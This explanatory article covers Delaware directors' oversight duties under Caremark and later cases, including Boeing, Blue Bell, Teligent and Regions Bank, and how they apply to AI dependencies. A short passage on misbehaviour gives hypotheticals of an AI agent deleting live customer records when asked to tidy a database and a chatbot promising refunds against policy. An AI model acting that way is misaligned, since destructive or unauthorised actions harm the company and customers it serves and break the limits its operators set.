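# Board oversight duties for AI dependencies and misbehaving AI systems

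## What boards are responsible for, and how AI enters the question

Board oversight of artificial intelligence is the area of company law and corporate governance that covers what directors must know and do about the AI systems their company builds or uses. It includes knowing which AI models the company relies on, managing its dependence on their suppliers, and learning of a misbehaving system in time to act. The requirements come from directors' liability law, internal control and auditing standards, and investor disclosure rules. Most of them predate AI, and no single statute sets out these tasks.

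### Boards, officers and Delaware

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. In the American system, they elect a board of directors to oversee the business, and the board retains officers, such as the chief executive, to manage it from day to day (McIntyre 2007, *An Overview of the Stockholder's Statutory Right to Corporate Books and Records*). Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* provides that a company's affairs "shall be managed by or under the direction of" its board. In a large company, officers do most of the managing under the board's direction. The aircraft maker Boeing, whose board has been the subject of two major oversight suits, had twelve directors for a workforce of more than 150,000. They met at least every two months and left closer study to committees, small groups of directors to whom a board may delegate most of its powers. Directors in this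 position know mainly what officers tell them, and Section 141 protects them when they rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts.

Directors owe the company a duty of care, roughly a duty to be informed and attentive, and a duty of loyalty, a duty to act honestly in its interests. In an oversight claim, also called a Caremark claim after a 1996 Delaware case, the plaintiff alleges that directors or officers failed in bad faith to oversee the company. Delaware courts treat that failure as a breach of the duty of loyalty, which is more serious than a breach of the duty of care.

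Most American case law on the subject comes from Delaware because a large share of big American companies are incorporated there. US courts settle disputes between a company, its directors and its shareholders under the law of the state of incorporation, wherever the company has its offices. Delaware also has a specialised business court, the Court of Chancery, whose judges sit without juries and give written reasons. Other courts defer to it. When Boeing shareholders brought oversight claims in a federal court in Virginia, that court dismissed them in December 2024 and called Chancery "a more appropriate venue". Delaware could lose this position, though. The law firm Akerman (2025) lists actual and threatened departures to Texas and Nevada among the reasons the state changed its law on shareholders' access to records in 2025.

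### How a derivative suit works

If directors harm a company, the right to sue them belongs to the company, and the board ordinarily decides whether the company sues. Because directors may be unwilling to sue themselves, the law lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. Any money recovered goes to the company.

The most recent Boeing case arose from an accident on 5 January 2024, when a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Boeing workers had removed four bolts for a repair and not put them back. Three public pension funds sued 25 current and former directors and officers. Morgan Zurn (2026), the judge in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the case on 13 August 2026.

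Such a suit begins with the company's own records. Section 220 of the Delaware Code allows any shareholder to inspect them for a "proper purpose", and investigating possible mismanagement counts as one. Delaware courts had gradually widened this right from formal documents to emails and text messages, as the law firm Cooley recounts in *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). In March 2025 the legislature narrowed it again. The statute now defines "books and records" as nine kinds of document:

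- the charter and the bylaws;
- minutes of shareholder meetings, general communications to shareholders and annual financial statements, each for the past three years;
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and the materials given to directors in connection with board or committee actions;
- certain contracts with shareholders;
- questionnaires on the independence of directors and officers.

The shareholder must make the demand in writing and under oath, and must describe the purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity". The records must also be "specifically related" to the purpose. If the company refuses, or does not answer within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order inspection. The new rules took effect on 25 March 2025 and, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), apply to all demands and proceedings except those from 17 February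 2025 or earlier. The rules look settled, because the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the contested parts of the same legislative package in February 2026 and the challengers had not attacked the inspection rules, as Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello (2026) note in *New Day, New Rules*.

A shareholder can still obtain some records outside the list. Where a company has no minutes or annual accounts, the court may order the "functional equivalent". For anything else, the shareholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary and essential. *Moran v. Unation, Inc* (Wright, 2025) was the first ruling on these terms. The former chief executive of an events-listing company wanted its financial records, the company failed to appear through a lawyer, and the magistrate granted nearly everything, including tax returns in place of missing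 accounts. According to A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* (2026), he read "compelling need" to cover records that are pivotal to the purpose and that the listed documents cannot supply. The case is a poor guide to contested ones, because nobody argued the company's side and the court had to take the shareholder's allegations as true.

It is still fairly easy for shareholders to get access to a company's records under Section 220. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) calls the proper-purpose test a low bar. In March 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a shareholder may support a demand with sufficiently reliable hearsay and, in exceptional circumstances, with evidence that arose after the demand (A&O Shearman, *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules*, 2026).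 The 2025 amendments, however, reduced what a successful shareholder receives.

Engineers' first warnings about a failing AI model tend to sit in chat messages, bug reports and test logs, none of which is on the list. They become available as of right only if somebody gave them to the board in connection with a decision. Minutes are on the list, but Coleman, King and Janvier (2026) argue in *Operational AI Washing* that their content determines whether they protect directors. An entry recording that the chief technology officer gave an update on AI and that no action followed would give no protection, they argue, while an entry would protect directors if it recorded that they asked about a backlog in checking an underwriting model and wanted written answers within 30 days.

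The shareholder must next file a complaint based on these records alone. Discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit compel each other to produce documents and testimony, is not available yet. Zurn held this in an earlier ruling in the Boeing case, reported in Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025). The company may hand over records on condition that the court can treat them as part of the complaint, so a judge can read a whole board paper and not only the sentence the plaintiff quoted. This hurt the Boeing plaintiffs. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) reports that their complaint contained, by the court's count, 95 pages of allegations drawn from routine board reports and presentations, and those same reports also described what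 management was doing about the problems.

Court of Chancery Rule 23.1 stops most derivative suits. Because the right to sue belongs to the company, a shareholder must first ask the board to bring the suit, or plead specific facts showing that the request would be futile because the directors could not decide on it impartially. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's 2021 *Zuckerberg* decision, the request is futile if at least half of the board gained a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability, or lacks independence from someone in either position. The Boeing plaintiffs made no request and relied on the likelihood of liability. A judge deciding who should control such a suit must therefore assess whether the directors would probably lose it, and must do so before any witness has testified.

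The defendants raise that question in their motion to dismiss. In the Boeing case, Zurn wrote that the analysis "begins and ends" with futility. The board had received many reports on manufacturing risks, but none was so clear a warning that ignoring it would imply bad faith. The directors therefore remained fit to decide whether Boeing should sue. The claims against thirteen officers failed too, because the decision to sue officers also belongs to the board. By then, more than two and a half years had passed since the accident.

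Oversight claims that survive a motion to dismiss can be expensive. An earlier suit over two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, survived one in September 2021. The parties settled that November for $237.5 million, payable to Boeing, and reforms that included a new board committee on aerospace safety. These claims almost never go to trial. An $8 billion claim against directors and officers of Meta, the owner of Facebook, did so in July 2025, and the parties settled on the second day. It was perhaps the first oversight claim against a public-company director to reach trial, according to an article listed on the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page.

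An exculpation clause makes the futility rule much harder to satisfy. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code lets a company's charter free directors and officers from paying damages for breach of duty, except for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law and improper personal gain. Under such a clause, a director who was merely careless, even grossly so, faces no substantial likelihood of liability and can still judge impartially whether the company should sue. In June 2026 a federal judge in Delaware dismissed a derivative suit because the shareholder had no claim that fell outside the clause, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Dismisses Derivative Action For Failure To Plead Demand Futility* (2026). Officers get less protection, because the statute does not allow a charter to exculpate them in suits brought on the company's behalf. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, in *2024 Caremark Developments*,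 attribute the historically high failure rate of oversight claims to the need to plead both bad faith and futility. When directors are exculpated, a shareholder alleging an ordinary oversight failure must plead bad faith to show that asking the board to sue would be futile.

### Three kinds of requirement

Liability rules determine when a director or officer must personally pay damages. Shareholders enforce these rules through derivative suits, which they bring in the company's name. Because a director who breaches a duty can owe damages with no fixed limit, the standard of fault is high.

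Control and supervisory standards are more demanding. They describe how a well-run company identifies risks, assigns responsibility, tests its safeguards and reports failures. Some are voluntary frameworks written by private bodies, while others have legal force. US public companies, for example, must assess each year their internal control over financial reporting, the processes that protect the accuracy of their accounts. Auditors and government supervisors check compliance, and the consequences of failure usually fall on the company, as repairs, fines or limits on its business. After the door-plug accident, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety in the United States, alleged 97 instances of non-compliance and capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. In 2021, Boeing had agreed to pay the FAA about $27 million over lapses in its oversight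 of suppliers, to be reduced by $10 million if it completed certain corrective actions.

Disclosure rules govern what a company tells investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, enforces them with penalties, and investors can sue for their losses. The company usually pays, but the SEC and investors can also pursue individuals. A company whose board oversees everything conscientiously can still break these rules by making misleading public statements.

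The Boeing litigation shows how much the three can differ over one event. The oversight claims failed for lack of bad faith. The regulator had imposed its production cap within three weeks of the accident, without having to prove anything about the directors' state of mind. An investor class action under federal securities law survived a motion to dismiss and was still pending when Zurn ruled. A lawyer's advice that a board faces little risk of personal liability for an AI failure may therefore be correct but cover only a small part of the company's exposure.

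### AI dependencies and misbehaviour

A company depends on AI when some part of its work would stop or go wrong if an AI system did. Such a dependency usually has layers. Suppose an insurer buys an assistant that reads claims and recommends payments. The software firm that sells the assistant rents the underlying model, a general-purpose AI model, from its developer, and the model runs in a cloud host's data centres. The insurer may have a contract only with the software firm, yet the developer can alter or retire the model and the cloud host can have an outage. If a second product from a different seller uses the same model or host, the insurer's list of direct suppliers understates its vendor concentration, the degree to which important work depends on a few companies.

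In this example the model's maker is a developer and the insurer is a deployer, a company that uses an AI system in its own business. Some companies are both.

Boards are used to overseeing dependence on suppliers. Spirit AeroSystems built roughly 70% of each 737 MAX, and the repair that led to the door-plug accident began with defective rivets in a fuselage Spirit had delivered. Boeing's directors received regular reports on Spirit's defects and approved a $100 million investment in the supplier in October 2023, which was part of the evidence that they had not ignored the problem. A board that does not know which AI model a product uses cannot ask for similar reports on that model's supplier.

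Misbehaviour means conduct by an AI system in use that breaks the law or the company's rules, or departs from the system's intended purpose, whatever the technical cause. A customer-service chatbot might promise a refund that company policy does not allow. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, might delete live customer records when told to tidy a database. A credit-scoring model might drift, meaning that its scores become less accurate after launch because borrowers and the economy have changed. This can happen without anyone altering the model or any alarm going off. Drift is in some ways the most awkward of these for a board because it does not happen at a single moment.

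AI errors in written work are more ordinary. Richards, Layton & Finger, one of the firms that defended Boeing's directors, apologised to the Court of Chancery for a filing with AI-generated errors, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. The law firm Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) opens with a scenario in which staff use an AI tool to draft a chief executive's answers for an earnings call, and one unchecked answer misdescribes the company's compliance with disclosure requirements. If the chief executive gave that answer, investors might have a disclosure claim. The lack of checking would be a control weakness even if the chief executive never gave it. The directors would face personal liability only if they had, in bad faith, failed to set up any oversight or disregarded warnings of such problems.

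*How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) points out that AI systems often work as black boxes, which complicates both routine monitoring and finding the cause of an incident. Most companies also lack the governance structures and director knowledge to match their use of AI, according to *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Alston & Bird.

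Delaware courts appear not to have ruled on an oversight claim about AI as of December 2026, so it is still unknown how they will treat one. On 14 May 2026 Bongiorno and colleagues wrote that no Delaware court had adjudicated an oversight claim about AI risk, and on 9 June Coleman and colleagues could still find no final decision. The Court of Chancery has considered AI in other kinds of case. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a ruling that a company may be liable for fraud if it lures investors by presenting non-working AI as a functioning product. In the four weeks to 19 November 2026, the daily news digest on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog listed a surge in AI-related securities suits and a Delaware challenge to Meta's plan to raise capital for AI, but no oversight ruling about AI. Without such a ruling, lawyers advising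 boards have to reason from cases about food, aircraft and opioids.

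## The duty to have a reporting system

Delaware law recognises two kinds of oversight failure. Either directors never tried to set up a system that brings important risks to the board, or they had one and consciously ignored what it reported. Lawyers call a claim about a missing system an information-systems or "prong-one" claim. Most of the law on these claims comes from three opinions, issued in 1996, 2006 and 2019. A 2025 ruling about a bankrupt drug maker shows how a court applies them today.

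### Caremark and Stone v. Ritter

Caremark International provided health care through about ninety branches. Federal law barred it from paying doctors for referring Medicare and Medicaid patients, and prosecutors alleged that it had disguised such payments as research grants and consulting fees. One Minneapolis doctor allegedly received more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Shareholders sued the directors, and the parties agreed to a settlement that required compliance reforms but no payment from the directors.

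Allen (1996), chancellor (chief judge) of the Court of Chancery, approved the settlement in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* and restated what directors must do to keep themselves informed. He did not need the restatement to hold anyone liable, because he thought the claims "extremely weak". Both sides wanted the settlement approved, so nobody argued hard against it.

An older precedent seemed to conflict with this duty. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court had held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing. Allen read this to mean only that directors may assume their employees are honest, not that a board can do without any system for informing itself. He wrote that the Supreme Court had since taken the board's role more seriously in its takeover cases, and that a board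 cannot supervise a company without timely information. The federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 had also steeply raised corporate penalties and rewarded companies with compliance programmes, which he thought no rational director could ignore.

Directors must therefore try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system that the board considers adequate. How detailed the system should be is a matter of business judgment, and Allen accepted that no system would catch every violation. His standard for liability requires much more than an inadequate system. A plaintiff must show a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as an "utter failure to attempt" to provide a reasonable system. Allen thought this high bar probably benefited shareholders because it would make qualified people more willing to serve as directors.

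Chancellor Allen had described the duty as part of the duty of care, which would have let exculpation clauses cover it. In *Stone v. Ritter*, Holland (2006), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, placed it under the duty of loyalty instead. He held that directors are liable if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls" and knew that they were not doing their job. The ruling kept damages available, but it also settled that a plaintiff must prove what the directors knew.

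The shareholders who sued in *Stone* could not show that the board lacked a reporting system. AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions, including some connected with a Ponzi scheme. The shareholders conceded that no red flags had reached the directors, so the case depended on whether the board had a system. A report that regulators had required the bank to commission from the accounting firm KPMG described a compliance department of nineteen professionals and a designated officer who had briefed the board every year for five years. A board committee reviewed the programme quarterly.

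The directors won, although a bureau of the US Treasury had concluded that the same programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight". Holland had to decide only whether the directors had tried to oversee the programme, not whether they had done it well, and he accused the plaintiffs of equating "a bad outcome with bad faith".

### Blue Bell's missing system

For more than a decade after *Stone*, it was unclear how much a board had to do to count as having tried. *Marchand v. Barnhill* clarified this in a case about Blue Bell Creameries, which made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015, an outbreak of listeria bacteria in its plants killed three people. The company recalled every product and laid off over a third of its workforce, and the resulting cash shortage forced it to accept an investment that diluted existing shareholders.

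Blue Bell's managers had received plenty of warning. From 2009, state inspectors and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) repeatedly cited its plants for problems such as condensation dripping into cartons. Tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. According to the complaint, none of this reached the directors. The board minutes for 2014 recorded a "good report" from a Texas environmental agency and a sanitation audit that "went well". The board met on 19 February 2015, six days after Texas health officials notified the company of more positive tests, but did not discuss listeria. The first recall began four days later.

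The Court of Chancery dismissed the case. Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, an outside laboratory and executives who reported to the board, so in that court's view the shareholder was really complaining that the controls had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, looked for a system at the level of the board and found that, on the facts alleged, Blue Bell had:

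- no board committee that dealt with food safety;
- no regular process or protocol that required managers to keep the board informed about it;
- no schedule, such as quarterly or twice a year, on which the board considered food-safety risks;
- no evidence in the minutes that managers had passed on the warnings they received, or that the board discussed food safety regularly.

The board had also received some favourable information about food safety while managers kept back reports that gave a very different picture.

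A board probably does not need every item on this list. Strine observed that directors usually defeat such claims by pointing to a relevant committee, a regular reporting protocol, or the board's use of outside monitors or consultants. Blue Bell's directors could point to none of these for food safety. They relied instead on the company's compliance with regulation. The company had to meet federal and state safety rules, inspectors visited its plants, and managers received the results. Strine answered that such rules are not usually directed at the board. Following them showed at most that managers had met standard requirements "in a nominal way", and the directors could still have known nothing about food safety.

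He gave a similar answer to the argument that managers regularly briefed the board on "operational issues". Managers mention some operational issue at almost every board meeting of every company, so if such briefings were enough, the duty would be "a chimera". The board itself must make the effort, by requiring reports on the risk rather than leaving managers to decide whether to mention it. The decision allowed the shareholder to proceed to discovery but did not find anyone liable.

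Plaintiffs have since modeled their complaints on the same omissions. When Boeing shareholders sued over the 737 MAX crashes, they alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for airplane safety, according to Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

### Teligent

McCormick (2025), in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, found almost the same gaps at Teligent, a New Jersey company that made generic creams and injectable drugs. Teligent needed FDA approval to sell each product, and the FDA may refuse approval to a company that breaks its manufacturing rules. Between September 2016 and August 2021, the FDA sent Teligent nine letters. Four were inspection notices, which listed five, six, ten and then fifteen possible violations. In a November 2019 warning letter, the FDA called the company's products "adulterated". Teligent filed for bankruptcy six weeks after the last notice.

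Its board had an audit committee, but the minutes of 30 committee meetings between 2017 and 2021 did not mention the FDA. No other committee covered drug regulation, and no protocol required managers to report on it. Less than a week after the first inspection notice, the chief executive suggested adding a slide about the inspection to a board presentation. The chief scientific officer objected that "we need to be aligned on what we say", and the slide was left out. The first mention of FDA problems in the board's minutes came more than a year later, when the chief executive described a new inspection and said he expected no effect on approvals. The following April the board renewed its committees' charters without changes.

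The plaintiff had advantages that a shareholder lacks, because a court-appointed administrator had taken control of Teligent's successor company and the company itself was suing. The plaintiff therefore did not have to show that asking the board to sue would be futile, faced a lower standard for its complaint, and had access to managers' emails. McCormick wrote that, given these advantages, it "should be no surprise" that most of the case survived.

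The claim that four directors had failed to set up a reporting system survived. McCormick called the facts "about as close to an utter failure as it gets". The directors argued that they must have been overseeing FDA compliance, because they knew about inspections and letters. McCormick answered that even if they did, managers choosing to tell them particular things at particular times did not amount to a reporting system.

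The lack of a reporting system supported the claim that the directors had failed to set one up, but it undermined the claim that they had ignored red flags, which failed. Managers decided what the board heard and how to present it, so McCormick could not reasonably infer that the directors understood how serious the letters were. Like the reporting-system claim, the claims against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer for failing to pass the warnings on survived. McCormick dismissed the claim against the chief financial officer and a separate claim of gross negligence against the officers.

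The court in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* has not found the defendants liable. In August 2026, McCormick (2026) allowed them to seek judgment without a trial only on their argument that some claims came too late. Their argument that they "did not 'utterly fail'" to set up a reporting system depends on disputed facts, and she was "far from convinced" that a trial was unnecessary.

### What makes a risk central

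No board can monitor everything, and Allen had said that directors need not have detailed information about every part of the business. Courts therefore concentrate on central risks, those so basic to the business that the board itself should have a way of monitoring them. Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" to Blue Bell and said a board must monitor the company's "central compliance risks". Lawyers tend to quote "mission critical", but McCormick warned in a footnote against letting it displace the other phrase. She wrote that although every mission-critical risk may be a central compliance risk, some central compliance risks may be less than mission critical. On this reading, a board cannot limit its attention to risks that could destroy the company.

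Both Blue Bell and Teligent would have had nothing to sell if the risk materialised. A large loss does not by itself show that the risk behind it was central. The pharmacy chain Walgreens agreed to pay $209.2 million over allegations that it had overfilled and overbilled insulin prescriptions, but in February 2024 the Court of Chancery described billing for a single product as "well beneath the board's typical purview". Weinstein and colleagues discuss the decision in their review of recent cases.

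It is less clear whether the duty covers risks that no law regulates. The opinions define the duty broadly. Allen wanted directors informed about "business performance" as well as legal compliance, and Strine included operational viability and financial performance. The best test is the suit over a Russian cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds. Reynolds (2022) reports in *Chancery Court Explains Dismissal, Short Life of SolarWinds Suit* that cybersecurity was mission critical for the company under *Marchand*, but that the court still dismissed the claim. Discussing the same ruling, Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim* explains that claims that survive have generally involved violations of statutes or regulations.

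Later decisions distinguished more firmly between business risk and illegality. ProAssurance, a medical liability insurer, took on a large and risky client and set aside too little money for claims. Such risks are among the most basic an insurer faces, but the court dismissed the case in October 2023 because the warnings concerned "business risks—not illegality". The court said directors have broad discretion as long as their company acts lawfully. Weinstein and colleagues still read some earlier decisions as allowing liability for business risks in extreme cases.

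A risk can therefore be central without being regulated, but a plaintiff who cannot point to a broken law will probably lose. ProAssurance's board had monitored its reserves closely, so the decision leaves open what would happen to directors who made no effort to monitor a central but unregulated risk.

### AI as the product and AI in the back office

A company that sells one AI product is in much the same position as Blue Bell, because it has little else to sell if the product injures customers or breaks the law. WilmerHale's *Managing Legal Risk in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that courts will treat AI as mission critical where it is integral to core products, safety-critical functions or heavily regulated operations. The sensible precaution for such a company is to make a committee responsible for the product's safety and legality, require managers to report on both,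 and schedule time for the board to discuss them.

Akin worries that fragmented AI regulation leaves directors without a compliance baseline that would assure them they had done enough. But Blue Bell's directors had such a baseline, and it did not protect them. Thin regulation may even help defendants, since a plaintiff would have fewer broken rules to point to.

Commentators disagree more about companies that merely use AI. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), a guest post on a blog about directors' and officers' liability, argues that a personal duty of oversight attaches whenever a company deploys AI. On this view, a board that treats the purchase as ordinary procurement could have a liability problem before the tool is even in use. The cases do not support so broad a duty. They focus on risks rather than technologies, and Allen required a plaintiff to show that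 the failure of oversight caused a loss. A retailer that uses AI to sort invoices probably needs nothing beyond its existing compliance reporting. WilmerHale advises companies with limited uses of AI against "unnecessarily elaborate governance structures".

The term "back office" describes where a tool sits without showing what depends on it. If a drug maker uses AI to review batch tests, the tool bears directly on the risk that Teligent's board neglected. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) also notes that AI increasingly shapes the information that oversight depends on. If an AI tool summarises regulators' letters for the directors and omits the serious ones, the fault lies in the board's own reporting system.

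### The paperwork objection

Nearly everything Blue Bell's board lacked would have left a paper record, so critics can fairly say the rule rewards paperwork. A company could create a committee, add a quarterly agenda item and carry on as before. Some legal advice, such as Zeberkiewicz and Greco's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2020), treats the decision partly as a reminder to document a board's deliberations adequately. The opinions also lend the objection some support, since Strine said his court was "not examining the effectiveness" of a system after the fact.

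The usual reply is that judges read the minutes for substance. Blue Bell's minutes hurt its directors because they showed that the board received good news but not the test results. Teligent had a functioning audit committee, but it dealt with the wrong subject. McCormick held that a court must look past the existence of a system to "some indicia of effectiveness", and cited two earlier cases in which claims survived even though the company had both an audit committee and an outside auditor. The same scrutiny can also help directors. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) ranks the latest Boeing opinion among the most detailed accounts of adequate oversight from a Delaware court.

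McCormick's test is hard to reconcile with Strine's remark about effectiveness. The most plausible way to do so is to treat a system's results as evidence of whether the directors were sincerely trying. If a committee never discusses the main risk in 30 meetings, a judge may doubt that anyone intended it to discuss that risk. At Walgreens, where the audit committee regularly heard from the chief compliance officer, the court refused to consider whether a different system would have worked better.

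This answers the objection when a committee exists only on paper, but not when a board sincerely runs a mediocre system. AmSouth's board arguably did that, and its directors owed none of the $50 million that the bank paid.

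## The duty to respond to warnings

Directors who have set up a reporting system can still be liable for ignoring a clear warning from it, under a red-flags or "prong-two" claim. Judges presume that directors respond to reports of legal trouble loyally and in good faith, so a slow or clumsy response is not enough to make them liable. Directors seldom admit that they knew they were neglecting their duty, so proof that they received a warning serves as indirect evidence that they knew.

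### Clovis and the first Boeing case

The first oversight claim to survive a motion to dismiss after *Marchand* concerned Clovis Oncology (Walsh and Mozal, *Observations on Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, 2019). Clovis was an early-stage drug company whose future depended largely on one trial of a lung cancer treatment. Shareholders alleged that the board had ignored red flags showing that the company's published trial data broke the protocols for such trials (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Delaware Court Again Finds Bad Faith Adequately Pled Against Directors*, 2019). Clovis withdrew the drug from FDA review. The investors said the company lost $1 billion in value, *Directors may face oversight liability* (2019) reports.

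The judge, Joseph Slights, took *Marchand* to mean that boards must oversee compliance more rigorously where outside regulation governs a company's mission-critical operations (Zeberkiewicz and Greco, 2019, *In re Clovis*). But he wrote that the duty "does not demand omniscience" and that overseeing business risk differs from overseeing compliance with the law. He also warned the plaintiffs that they might struggle to connect the board's failure to the company's loss. Zurn relied on all three points when she dismissed the Boeing case in 2026.

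Zurn had also decided the earlier Boeing case, over the two 737 MAX crashes. She let it proceed in 2021 because, as Debevoise recounts, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. She also treated the first crash as a red flag that the directors had seen and ignored. Besides creating a safety committee, Boeing agreed in the settlement to appoint at least three directors with relevant expertise and to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair. The board had been working under these arrangements for about two years when the door plug blew off in January 2024.

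### What Boeing's directors were told

The record in the second case was very different. The board discussed safety at every meeting, and each time managers presented an update on safety and quality risks in the commercial aircraft business. The chief aerospace safety officer reported twice a year. The Aerospace Safety Committee, made up of independent directors with technical or safety expertise, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received four main kinds of report:

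- risk register reports, which tracked manufacturing and record-keeping problems and the efforts to fix them;
- in-service safety reports on recent incidents and their causes, intended to reach directors within 24 hours or as soon as reasonably practicable;
- progress reports on the safety management system, including the channel through which employees could raise concerns;
- "special attention" reports on matters such as the rate of rework, meaning repairs to earlier defects.

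A separate audit committee received a yearly report on the main compliance risks.

The plaintiffs argued that Boeing's reports contained dozens of red flags, which they set out over 95 pages. They did not claim that Boeing lacked a reporting system. The reports covered an inexperienced workforce, debris left inside aircraft, misuse of tools and parts, poor record-keeping, retaliation against employees who raised concerns, and defects in the fuselages that Spirit supplied. Zurn thought the theory was far too broad, since it would make nearly every update on manufacturing risk a red flag, and she agreed with the defence that the term would then lose its meaning.

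### When a warning counts

Zurn drew her test from earlier rulings. A warning must be so clear that ignoring it implies conscious disregard of duty. The directors must actually have seen it, it must point to misconduct similar to what caused the harm, and it must concern more than ordinary business risk. She grouped the plaintiffs' allegations, and each group failed at least one requirement.

The "stamping" reports were the hardest for the defence to answer. Boeing's workers stamp a record to certify that they have completed a manufacturing step, and some had been certifying steps incorrectly. In 2022 and 2023 managers told the directors that production and quality, including stamping, was a high-priority risk. In 2023 they added that the rate of non-compliance had stayed "steady" since 2021 and that efforts to reduce it had not yet brought meaningful improvement. But in the same reports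 they described a root-cause analysis, new mandatory training and simpler work instructions. Zurn concluded that the board had learned that management was working on a continuing risk, and had received no sign that it needed to step in itself. A more demanding board might have asked for a different plan after three years without progress. Failing to ask would be careless at most, and under Delaware law an unsuccessful attempt to fix a problem does not usually suggest bad faith.

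The warning closest to the accident concerned removal records, which workers must create when they take parts off an aircraft. The workers who removed the door plug's four bolts created none. The directors knew that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of compliance actions, but the complaint did not allege that they knew what these were about. The plaintiffs worked out the connection later, from a plea agreement that Boeing negotiated with prosecutors in 2024. Zurn held that nobody had brought this warning to the directors' attention.

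Other warnings, about debris, unapproved parts and missing tools, were too loosely connected to the accident. These problems can all make an aircraft dangerous, but the plaintiffs did not allege that any of them contributed to the blowout.

The board knew that Boeing had many new workers and, according to one report, faced the "Toughest Recruiting Environment in Decades". None of the workers on the door plug job that day had experience of opening and closing one. The warning about the workforce was therefore arguably connected to the harm, but Zurn classed it as a business risk because employing inexperienced people is lawful. In her view, the complaint contained at most a set of "yellow flags".

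The plaintiffs also argued that the board had chosen production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. Delaware courts hold directors liable for deliberately breaking the law to make money. The leading example is a 2011 ruling about Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive allegedly flouted mine-safety laws to cut costs. But the Boeing plaintiffs did not allege that the targets themselves were illegal, and their complaint showed that Boeing had repeatedly postponed production increases. In April 2022, managers expected to reach 38 aircraft a month by the end of the year, but by December they had moved the date to mid-2023.

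The plaintiffs also got no help from related claims under federal securities law that had survived a motion to dismiss in Virginia. Those claims concerned what Boeing had told investors about its safety oversight. Zurn held that they did not show whether the directors had conducted that oversight in bad faith, particularly as the federal court had not explained its reasoning.

### Regions Bank and deliberate delay

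Less than a year earlier, McCormick (2025), in *Brewer v. Turner*, had allowed a red-flags claim over overdraft fees to proceed against the directors of Regions Bank. Regions approved card purchases when customers had enough money to cover them, but charged a fee if other payments left the account short by the time the purchase settled. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, found that this practice was illegal and had lasted from August 2018 to July 2021. Regions paid $191 million in 2022, about $141 million of it to customers and the rest as a penalty.

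Two board committees monitored the relevant rules, and McCormick saw "no straight-faced argument" that the bank lacked a reporting system. She also rejected most of the alleged red flags. The plaintiff had not shown that the directors knew of a 2016 regulatory webinar or of other banks' settlements over similar fees. Senator Cory Booker wrote to Regions in 2017 to ask about its overdraft practices, but the illegal practice had not yet begun. In 2020, senators wrote to fifteen banks, but only to urge them to suspend fees during the pandemic. A July 2018 Federal Reserve bulletin did address the practice, and the directors discussed the bulletin in 2019, but McCormick doubted that it was a red flag on its own.

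In November 2019 Jeffrey Lee, the bank's former deputy general counsel, sent a draft lawsuit alleging that Regions had fired him for objecting to the fees. He explained why they were illegal and alleged that executives were postponing the change until they found a way to replace the revenue. Regions settled with Lee that month and hired a law firm to review the practice. In December the board heard that the changes would take another 14 to 18 months. The fees ended in July 2021, about 20 months after Lee's complaint.

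The directors argued that they had responded, just not as fast as the plaintiff wanted. McCormick replied that "everyone knows that delay can be intentional". The CFPB had found that Regions could have stopped sooner but kept charging customers while it looked for income to replace what it would lose. McCormick held that when a board consciously delays ending conduct it knows is illegal, the delay supports an inference of bad faith. She called hiring lawyers "a good thing" but said it could not excuse the directors by itself. She contrasted the case with a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, whose directors had learned of widespread sexual harassment but escaped liability because the company then changed its policies, rebuilt its training and opened a new hotline.

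McCormick then considered each director separately. She dismissed the claims against the four who had left the board before Lee's complaint arrived and the five who had joined after the fees stopped. Thirteen others remain in the case.

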